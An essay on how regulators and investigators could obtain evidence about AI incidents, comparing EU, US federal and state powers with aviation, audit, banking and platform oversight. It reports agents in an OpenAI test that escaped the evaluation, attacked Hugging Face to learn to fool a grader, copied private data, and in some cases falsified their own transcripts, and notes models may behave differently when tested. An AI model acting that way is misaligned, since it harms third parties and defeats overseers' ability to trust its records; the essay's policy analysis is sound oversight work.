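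KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November and has imposed no penalty. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Bloomberg quoted the Commission as saying that it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. Earlier headlines about an EU investigation were therefore premature, at least in the legal sense.

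The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting its reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the argument is that the Act covers models on the market but not models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example.

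This reading would let the Commission investigate an escape but do little to prevent one, because the rules would begin to apply only when the safeguards failed. People familiar with the matter suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. KultureGeek also points to a duty under Article 55 to assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing a model. This argument looks stronger to me than the one about escape, because it would not depend on where the model was when the harm occurred.

 

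OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that predates the Commission's power to impose fines. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, almost three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duties on providers of new models already applied.

The AI Office may also struggle to use what it receives. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In a later open letter, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, for example about computing use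 and test results.

### American demands under consumer and general law

Congress has not passed an equivalent of Articles 91 to 93, though bills are pending, so American officials have had to use existing investigative powers.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, relays an Axios report that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also plans to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. If it sent one to METR, it could in principle ask for the unredacted report on the Hugging Face incident, including the extracts from the agents' reasoning that OpenAI would not let the investigators publish.

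An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News. The outlet's article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency is looking for potential consumer protection violations. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and allows the agency to demand documents, written answers and testimony while it investigates them. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. In mid-October the FTC was still gathering evidence for a possible lawsuit.

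The consumer protection purpose shapes what the FTC can ask. To show deception, the agency would have to compare what a company told customers with what the company did. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering this comparison. If a company had advertised its testing as secure while its staff knew that agents were getting out, the incident logs would be evidence that the advertising was misleading. To show unfairness, the FTC would need to find substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. The private data that OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging Face might support an unfairness claim, depending on whose data it was.

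Other safety questions are harder to fit into consumer law. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked a third party to learn how to fool a grader that did not exist. This may be the most important fact about the incident for making future models safe, but it has little to do with how OpenAI treated its customers. A dangerous ability in a model that no customer has used also has little to do with the treatment of customers. If a company objected to questions about such a model, the FTC would have to explain how they concerned consumers.

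The limit is less strict than it sounds, because one document can serve several purposes. FTC staff who read an incident log obtained under consumer law learn the same things as officials who obtain it under safety law. One of the FTC's general industry studies, which need no specific law-enforcement purpose, would suit a safety inquiry better, but the October demands concern possible violations by two companies.

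California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI two weeks earlier, on 30 September. CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that his inquiry began with the Hugging Face breach and now covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models. Bonta said that developers are legally responsible for ensuring that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing and development. On that view, his office could ask about the research model without first linking it to a customer.

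CBS News does not name the law behind the subpoena. The likely basis is California's Government Code, which lets the attorney general subpoena records and witnesses in an investigation. This power is broad, but it sets no safety standard for judging the answers, so Bonta's office would have to find another law that OpenAI may have broken, such as the state's rules on computer crime or unfair competition. The day after the announcement, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident.

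### What state AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. How much information these laws produce depends on what each one requires developers to report or have checked.

The incident reporting rule in California's SB 53 applies to a "critical safety incident", which the statute defines largely by its consequences. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

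The Hugging Face breach fell outside this definition, as Goyal and colleagues noted. There were no reported injuries, and nothing published suggests damage close to $1 billion. The attack also grew out of an evaluation, which may have exempted it. This point is more debatable than the others because ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would deceive their developer or attack a third party. Even if the exception for evaluations did not apply, a regulator would still have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

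The exception makes sense for ordinary testing. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in their models, and the state would learn little from a report each time they succeed. But an agent that breaks into a real company during a test is a different case from one that misbehaves in a sealed environment. A rule requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems would have covered the Hugging Face breach without sending officials large numbers of routine test results. Under the Commission official's reading, the EU Act makes roughly the same distinction.

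New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so it could not have applied in July. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline would help officials ask for evidence while memories and logs are fresh, but not if the company has yet to recognise the incident.

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to this kind of reporting. A regular audit could find weak isolation between a test environment and the internet before any agent exploits it, which neither an incident report nor a subpoena is likely to do. But an auditor checks a company against a standard and may have no reason to examine the run that later goes wrong. An official who wanted the transcripts of that run would still need a separate power to demand them.

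### Existing powers compared

The table covers powers to demand information, and its last row covers the state reporting laws. A company that refuses an FTC demand or a state subpoena faces no automatic fine, so officials must ask a court to order it to comply.

| Power | Holder | Documents | Testimony | Model access | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 (models) | European Commission, through the AI Office | Any information needed to assess compliance | No power to interview | Yes, including weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
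| EU AI Act, Article 75a (certain AI systems) | AI Office | Yes, including copies made during inspections in the EU | Recorded explanations from staff during an inspection | Access to the AI system, with explanations | Up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for false or incomplete information, according to Mondaq |
| Civil investigative demand | FTC | Yes, if relevant to suspected unfair or deceptive practices | Yes | No express right to test a model | Court order to comply, then contempt |
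| State subpoena | California attorney general | Yes, if relevant to the investigation | Yes, under the likely legal basis | No express right to test a model | Court order to comply, then contempt |
| State AI laws: SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | California, New York and Illinois | Reports that each law specifies; SB 315 adds outside audits | Not part of the reporting duty | Not part of the reporting duty | Civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 |

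## How accident investigators and review boards get their evidence

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates why planes, trains and ships crash and recommends ways to prevent further accidents. It does not decide who was to blame or who should pay, whereas the officials now questioning OpenAI and Anthropic mostly want to know whether a company broke a rule. The NTSB nevertheless has strong powers to compel evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2021 to do similar work on computer security, had no such powers and relied on cooperation.

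### From the crash site to the final report

An investigation begins when the NTSB learns of an accident and the head of the relevant office decides to launch one. After a major accident, a "go team" of specialists travels to the site under an investigator-in-charge. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency then gathers facts, analyses them, determines a probable cause, adopts a report and presses others to act on its recommendations. The NTSB tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months.

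An aircraft's operator must preserve evidence as soon as an accident happens, without waiting for an official request. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recordings and the maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody of them. Nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, prevent further damage or protect the public. The operator must also keep every internal report and memo about the accident until the NTSB says otherwise.

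Once on the scene, the NTSB has priority over other federal agencies in examining wreckage and interviewing witnesses, unless the case looks criminal. It alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence. Its investigators may copy records of any date, question anyone with relevant knowledge, and issue subpoenas.

The NTSB enforces its subpoenas through the federal courts, as the FTC does. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly and without authority removes, conceals or withholds part of a crashed aircraft faces up to ten years in prison. The maximum civil fine in 2021 was $1,742 for each day of a violation, too little to matter to an aircraft manufacturer. The NTSB's leverage comes mainly from the courts, the threat of prosecution, and companies' wish to take part in the investigation.

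### Borrowing the manufacturer's engineers

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates between 1,200 and 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year (its web pages give different figures). It can't employ an expert on every engine and control system, so it designates companies and other organisations as "parties" to an investigation if they can supply expertise it needs (NTSB, *The Party System*). A major investigation can involve more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, has a right to take part.

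A manufacturer sends engineers to an NTSB investigation, and may not send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Where practical, the engineers should not have been directly involved in the accident. They join groups led by NTSB investigators, each covering a subject such as engines or maintenance records. Every member of a group signs its field notes and can record an objection to them, under the guidance attached to NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. Members also comment on the draft factual report, but the NTSB investigator makes the final decision on its contents.

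NTSB staff then do the analysis without the parties, although each party may submit its own view of the cause, which goes into the public file. The board's members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause.

In return for a place in an investigation, companies agree not to withhold any relevant information, and not to release information from the investigation without permission. They must also hand over the findings of any internal review prompted by the accident, marking any passages they consider privileged. OpenAI accepted no such conditions for the Hugging Face inquiry.

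A company benefits by learning early what went wrong, so it can fix other aircraft. Its engineers can also be present while investigators take the evidence apart. The families of the dead have no such access. Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* notes that courts have upheld the exclusion of their lawyers, despite complaints that dismantling an engine can spoil the evidence.

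Critics have long objected to this reliance on companies with a stake in the outcome. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* questioned the independence of NTSB investigations and reported that the agency had fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended that the NTSB strengthen the party process rather than abandon it. That seems right, because few people outside these companies understand a particular aircraft.

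An accident in January 2024 shows why the NTSB needs manufacturers' help but can't depend on their goodwill. A panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. Investigators could tell from marks on the recovered panel that the four bolts meant to hold it in place had been missing. Only Boeing could explain why, because its workers had opened the panel for a repair at the factory the previous September. The company had made no record of the job.

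Two months after the accident, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not given investigators the names of the 25 people on its door team. Boeing supplied the full list that day and said it had named some employees early on. In June, after Boeing discussed non-public details of the investigation with reporters, the NTSB kept Boeing as a party to the investigation but cut off its access to investigative information and said it would subpoena any further records it needed.

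The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. According to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, the NTSB also listed the FAA's weak enforcement as a contributing factor. The physical evidence had shown what failed, but investigators needed information from Boeing's staff to learn how the factory had allowed it to happen. They had subpoena power throughout, but they seem to have needed a public hearing to get a complete list of names.

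The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. The FAA must consider them but can decide how to respond, and Senator Richard Blumenthal has complained that many are not carried out. This weakness arguably helps the NTSB get evidence, because companies are answering questions from a body that cannot ground their planes. However, the NTSB may share factual information with the FAA, which can, so the separation is far from complete.

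### What stays out of court

The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over matters the report covers. A company can therefore help the NTSB find the cause without giving the other side an official finding to read to a jury. The rule also lets the board write plainly about causes without effectively deciding who wins a lawsuit.

Under the regulations, as published in eCFR, the government's online edition, the ban applies only to the report that contains the board's conclusions, not to the investigator's factual report. According to Daily Journal, private lawyers will ultimately obtain the factual material through freedom of information law. Companies that take part in an investigation also agree that in later lawsuits they will not claim privilege over information they received through it.

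Litigants still dispute what counts as factual information from an NTSB investigation and what counts as part of the report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible. The court nevertheless struck out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. Cockpit voice recordings have separate protection. A court can order a company to hand over an unpublished recording if a party needs it for a fair trial, but must restrict its use to the case.

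If an engineer tells the NTSB that a part was badly designed, the company's opponents in a lawsuit may still learn of it. However, the law bars them from using the board's view that the bad design caused the crash as evidence. This probably makes companies more candid, since the official finding would likely be the most damaging document in any lawsuit. It is hard to tell how much, because companies also face subpoenas and want to keep their place in the investigation. Immunity for individual witnesses would be a much stronger protection.

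### A board that had to ask

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021. Its members came from federal agencies and private companies, and all had other jobs. Its first review covered a serious security flaw in the open-source software Log4j that affected organisations around the world. Nearly 80 organisations and individuals contributed to that review, though none was legally required to. The second review covered Lapsus$, a group of hackers who extorted companies and government agencies.

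In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it a subpoena power. The department's draft law, CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, came with an analysis that describes the new powers as a response to gaps the board had identified. CISA is the department's cybersecurity agency. Under the draft:

- the board's chair would first ask a company for documents or testimony
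- if the answer was deficient, two-thirds of the federal members voting could approve a subpoena
- members from outside government could recommend a subpoena but not vote on it, since they might work for a competitor
- if the company still refused, the attorney general could take it to court.

The draft's most useful idea is to give material that a company provides at the chair's request protections that subpoenaed material would not have. The public could not obtain the requested material under freedom of information law, litigants could not use it in court, and regulators could not take enforcement action against the company based solely on it. A company would thus have had a good reason to answer the request, and the board might seldom have needed to issue a subpoena.

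The drawback is that a company could stop regulators from acting on evidence of its own misconduct by handing it over, unless they found it independently. The NTSB's rules give companies no such protection. Such protection would be a large concession to AI developers, whose records may be the only evidence of what happened.

Three witnesses discussed the proposal at a January 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, published as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs the security company Red Queen Dynamics, said that the two reviews had produced advice her field already knew, to "patch stuff and use better multifactor authentication". She wanted the reviews to trace each point where a process had failed. She thought the real answers were often about three layers deeper than what companies were, as far as she knew, telling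 the board.

Wheeler still opposed giving subpoena power to the board as it then stood. If the NTSB worked the same way, she said, its investigators would be the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer. She wanted a civilian agency with full-time investigators, and thought it should be able to compel testimony.

John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 large technology companies, called the request for subpoena power premature because a 2022 law was about to require companies to report cyber incidents to CISA, and nobody yet knew how much those reports would contain. He also feared that subpoenas would damage CISA's working relationship with companies. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, disagreed, arguing that the board's work supplies detail that incident reports lack. He regarded a subpoena as an ordinary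 tool of investigation, and a less threatening one when the body issuing it cannot punish anyone.

Herr's argument is stronger on the value of reports, for the same reason that a summary filed under SB 53 cannot replace the logs behind it. But there was little evidence that the board had suffered from its lack of power to compel disclosure. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked the witnesses what obstacles the board had met, none of them named a company that had refused to cooperate. Part-time members and a poor choice of subject could also explain the board's shallow advice. Miller said his members had doubts about the Lapsus$ review because it studied a group of hackers and repeated recommendations that others had already made.

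The board's next report, in April 2024, was much tougher. It examined how hackers linked to China had broken into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and read the mail of senior US officials. Microsoft cooperated, but the board still concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate and that the intrusion had been preventable. The board's repeated questions also got Microsoft to correct its published account of how the hackers had probably obtained a crucial signing key. The company had published the account in September 2023 and told the board in November that it was inaccurate, but did not update it publicly until March 2024.

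A body without subpoena power can evidently produce a damning report if the company cooperates and the members ask good questions. Microsoft had special reasons to cooperate, since the US government was a major customer and a victim. Even so, the board never learned how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft did not know either. The company had said it no longer had logs that could show the theft, and a subpoena would not have recovered them.

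In January 2025, soon after President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone networks. Congress had not passed a 2023 proposal to establish the board in law, so no statute protected it. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a new board for cyber and AI incidents. A statute helps protect a board's independence but does not guarantee it. The NTSB is established by statute, yet Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended.

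### How far the comparison holds for AI

Regulators specify what an airliner's recorders must capture, and manufacturers build them to survive a crash. AI developers design their own logs, decide how long to keep them, and can alter or delete them. Flight recorders sometimes lose evidence too. The voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines flight kept running after the plane landed and recorded over the sound of the accident. Investigators could still tell from marks on the panel that bolts were missing, which was not recorded in any document, but a deleted AI transcript may leave no trace.

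The Hugging Face investigators could estimate how much they were missing only because they could compare the transcripts with a second record, the agents' message board. An AI investigation will often need a second source, such as the victim's security logs or a cloud provider's records of computing use. Developers could also store transcripts where neither the agents nor the staff running a test can change them, which would keep agents from falsifying their own transcripts, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

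Aviation's duty to preserve evidence would also need changing. An airline knows when one of its planes has crashed, but OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack for about a week. If its duty had begun only when it found out, any logs it routinely deleted might already have been gone. A better rule would require developers to keep transcripts of their most capable agents for a fixed period, whether or not anything seems to have gone wrong. Storing the transcripts would cost money, and some would contain users' private data, though transcripts of internal tests should raise fewer privacy problems.

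AI investigators have an advantage over air accident investigators, who cannot repeat a crash with one part changed. An investigator who has the model can run it repeatedly, change one instruction and count how often its behaviour changes. They could test whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if their instructions had said that nobody would read their transcripts. Rerunning a model also leaves the original evidence intact, whereas dismantling an engine can destroy evidence.

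To reproduce the attack, investigators would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the software around it, a working copy of the environment in which it acted and a safe place to run the model. With about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, small random differences could change the course of a second run, so a failure to reproduce the attack would prove little. The model might also behave differently if it detected the test. The Hugging Face investigators could not run the research model at all. A power to order a company to preserve a model, and later to restore it under controlled conditions, would be at least as valuable as the NTSB's control over the testing of wreckage.

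The party system is harder to transfer. After an air crash, the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers and the pilots' union may all take part in the investigation, and they often have reasons to challenge one another's accounts. The FAA brings its own technical knowledge of the aircraft. After an incident inside an AI company, the developer may be almost the only party that understands the system. Hugging Face could have contributed to an investigation of the July attack, but it could not have explained how OpenAI trained the model. Rival developers have relevant skills, but they would also have a commercial interest in the result, the conflict Miller's members worried about on the cyber board.

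A body investigating an AI developer could borrow the developer's engineers under the NTSB's restrictions, which keep lawyers off the technical team, exclude company staff from the analysis, and bar the company from conducting a private internal review. The body would need enough experts of its own to notice if a borrowed engineer was steering the investigation. The NTSB's threat to exclude a company that misbehaves would also be less effective against an AI developer. When the NTSB cut Boeing off, Boeing lost access to evidence that the board was collecting from others. An AI developer that already holds nearly all the evidence would lose very little, so the body would have to use its subpoena power much sooner.

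## How financial auditors, bank supervisors and platform regulators get information

The bodies that oversee auditors, banks and large online platforms collect information all the time, mostly from companies under no suspicion, whereas accident investigators arrive after something has gone wrong and leave when they have finished their report. Regular access might have helped at OpenAI, where staff saw warning signs two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

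### Company audits and the board that inspects them

Every company listed on a US stock exchange must hire an outside accounting firm to audit its accounts each year. A committee of the company's directors chooses the firm, and the company pays it. An auditor that upsets its client may therefore lose the work. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues.

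Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It limited the consulting that auditors may do for the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through a compulsory fee. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

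The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can demand documents and testimony from an audit firm and its staff. If they refuse, it can suspend or cancel the firm's registration, which is a more immediate threat than a lawsuit because an unregistered firm may not audit listed companies. The PCAOB has less power over the audited companies and must ask the SEC to subpoena them.

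The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes how inspectors used this access to review parts of 64 Deloitte audits. They chose 48 mainly for their risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies particular topics picked the other four. In three of the 64, Deloitte had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. At one consumer goods company, for example, it had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue.

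The inspectors saw only Deloitte's files and what its clients had published. They had no direct access to the clients' managers or books, so they often could not tell whether a badly audited company's accounts were wrong. A similar board for AI auditors would be limited in the same way if it could read the auditors' notes but not the developers' logs.

The PCAOB does not name the audited companies in its reports. It must also keep its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB published parts of two older reports because the problems had not been fixed in time. The rule gives firms a good reason to fix problems quickly. For AI the delay would probably need to be much shorter, since a developer may replace its best model several times within 12 months.

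Inspections work badly if a firm knows in advance what the inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, through former PCAOB staff it had hired and a contact still at the board. KPMG staff then reviewed and revised their files on some of those audits. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams. An AI developer that knew which transcripts an examiner would request could similarly review and revise them first.

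Foreign governments can also block access. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities kept the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. They allowed inspections in 2022, after Congress passed a law that would have stopped Americans trading the shares of companies whose auditors could not be inspected. The first inspection reports, in 2023, identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits reviewed.

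### Who inspects the inspectors?

In its latest inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in a smaller share of audits by the four largest firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the share fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the number of audits with serious deficiencies fell from 18 of 64 to three of 64 in one year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

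CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. An audit firm has 30 days to contest a draft report with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. Both steps are confidential. The board's reports on all four firms had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to drop findings, but describes this as speculation.

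The Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry group, instead attributes the lower rates to firms' progress in fixing earlier problems in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). Other figures are inconclusive. CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds that chance alone produced the lower rates at 1 in 14,000, but the PCAOB warns that it inspects a different mix of audits each year. Rates have also been low before, at 12% for the same four firms in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

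The inspectors still find faults. Flook reports deficiency rates of 34% and 33% at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives 66% for audits of brokerage firms. These numbers are compatible with better work at the four largest firms, but also with special treatment for them. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, PCAOB Auditor Enforcement Plummeted In 2025* that PCAOB fines for auditing failures dropped sharply in 2025.

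The public can't find out which explanation is right, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that Congress or the directors who hire the auditors could ask for them. A body that inspects AI auditors should probably have to publish the number of findings it dropped after a company objected, even if it keeps the details secret.

### Bank examiners

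Bank supervisors are officials who examine banks directly. US law lets examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Most banks get a full examination every 12 to 18 months, but the largest ones face nearly continuous examination.

Bennett's *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes how this works at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which in 2014 had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. The teams spend most of their time reading the banks' daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. They also meet bank staff at every level and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" It would have been useful to ask OpenAI this question when it restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

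Examiners mainly check how a bank manages its risks, and look at the underlying data when they doubt what the bank has told them. Finance workers must use company email and messaging for business, so that supervisors can read their messages later. Bennett points out that workers can still talk privately in person.

The examiners' findings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them. Bad news about a bank can cause its customers to withdraw their money, and banks are probably franker in private. The public therefore usually learns how well supervisors did their job only after a bank has failed, when government inspectors or Congress investigate.

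One such failure was Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers withdrew $42 billion in a day in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had noticed many of the problems but underestimated how serious they were, and did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had also grown so fast that it had only recently moved to the team that supervises larger banks.

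More power to demand documents would hardly have helped, since the supervisors already had most of the information they needed. An AI supervisor could easily end up in the same position, with a long list of open concerns about a company that improves its models faster than anyone resolves the concerns.

Supervisors commonly charge banks for supervision. The fees spare taxpayers the cost, but they can make a supervisor dependent on the banks that pay the most. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had provided as much as 15% of the fee income of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Banks could also switch supervisors by changing their type of licence, so the office had a reason to keep them happy. Congress later abolished the office.

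### The UK's skilled persons

British financial regulators can make a firm pay for an expert to examine it. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may require a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The FCA decides what the report must cover. It can appoint the expert itself or let the firm choose one, subject to the FCA's approval. Companies that provide or have provided services to the firm must give the expert reasonable help, and the courts can enforce this duty.

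This arrangement could suit AI well. A regulator that can't hire enough people who understand frontier models could appoint an organisation such as METR for a particular job and require the developer to pay. The regulator would choose the questions and dates, whereas OpenAI had a large say in both during the Hugging Face inquiry.

A skilled person can still take a long time and achieve little. In January 2014 the FCA appointed the consulting firm Promontory to examine how a unit of the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small businesses in financial difficulty. Promontory delivered its final report in September 2016 and found that inappropriate treatment had been widespread. The bank set aside £400 million for refunds and compensation.

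The FCA published only summaries. British law restricts its disclosure of confidential information it receives, and the full report was not public until a parliamentary committee published it in February 2018. That July the FCA announced that it could not discipline the bank's managers, because its rules did not cover most of the lending in question. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it had the power to order a report on internal models but not to act on the results.

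### Audits and researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create, for example to elections or children, and take steps to reduce them. Every year they must pay for an independent audit. The company chooses the auditor, who must not have done related consulting for it in the previous 12 months. It must give the auditor access to data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The company publishes the report, from which it may remove confidential passages, and the European Commission gets the full version.

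Independently of these audits, the Commission can demand information, inspect premises, and order a platform to explain its algorithms, though it can interview only people who consent. Christoph notes that fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for providers of AI models.

The DSA also lets outside researchers who want to study risks to the public request data from platforms. They apply to a national authority, which checks their independence and security arrangements. If the authority approves the request, the platform must provide the data or propose an alternative. The EU AI Act has no equivalent for researchers outside its scientific panel, so an academic who suspects that a model behaves differently inside the company has no legal process for obtaining the logs.

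Enforcement has been slow. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but fined none of them in the first year. It issued its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025. The Commission found that X's blue check marks misled users, that its advertisement archive was inadequate, and that it had failed to give researchers access to public data.

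That took about two years. Christoph writes that the DSA team had more staff than the AI Office and had long experience of competition cases. The AI Office may well need at least as long to reach a decision on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The case for supervising AI developers

Some researchers want officials to supervise AI developers roughly as they supervise banks. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes a law that would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Officials would then receive regular reports, request further information and observe internal meetings. At first they might mainly pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

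The main argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules to write. Rules about a fast-moving technology go out of date, and strict ones may burden companies to prevent risks that never appear. Supervisors can start lightly and become stricter as they learn. They can also ask about things lawmakers did not foresee. For example, a supervisor could have asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, which California's reporting rule did not cover.

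Bennett adds that companies find it easier to meet the literal requirements of a fixed report than to prepare for questions they can't predict. He also expects the most serious risks to arise while companies use their best models internally, when there may be no release to trigger a test. He counts only three to six US companies at the frontier, so the cost looks manageable. Supervising six developers with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's in 2014 would take at most 120 people, fewer than the 160 that Pour Demain recommended for the EU's supervision of general-purpose models.

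In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could achieve the goal. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions. The last condition seems the most doubtful, because it depends on whether a government can hire people who understand the models. Wills hopes that public service and decision-making power will attract some of them despite the lower pay.

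### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when officials serve the interests of the companies they oversee instead of the public's. Bennett distinguishes material capture, for example through the prospect of a well-paid job at the company, from cultural capture, in which officials come to see things as the company's staff do. He thinks supervision makes both worse than other kinds of regulation do, because supervisors have wide discretion and use it largely in private. They might instead make unreasonable demands, and this too would be hard for outsiders to see.

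Wills has collected remedies from finance and nuclear power, which Bennett quotes. They include:

- moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years
- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised
- having more than one agency supervise the same company
- asking other organisations to review the supervisors' work
- examining the same issue at several companies at once.

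Some of these remedies would have drawbacks in AI. A supervisor who moves on takes years of knowledge about a company with them. A long waiting period before supervisors could join a developer would deter candidates, since developers are among the few other employers who need their skills. Examining several companies at once seems the most promising remedy. If officials asked every developer how it isolates its test environments, a supervisor who had been too lenient with one company would have to explain why they had accepted a weaker answer.

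None of this would protect supervisors from pressure by their own government. If the suspicions about the PCAOB are right, the pressure there came from the SEC and new board members, and rotating the inspectors would not have stopped it.

### Private auditors for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues prefer to have private organisations do most of the examining, under public oversight, because they doubt governments' expertise and don't want to concentrate power over AI in one institution. They looked at food safety, consumer products, aviation, computer security and financial auditing for practices to copy and mistakes to avoid.

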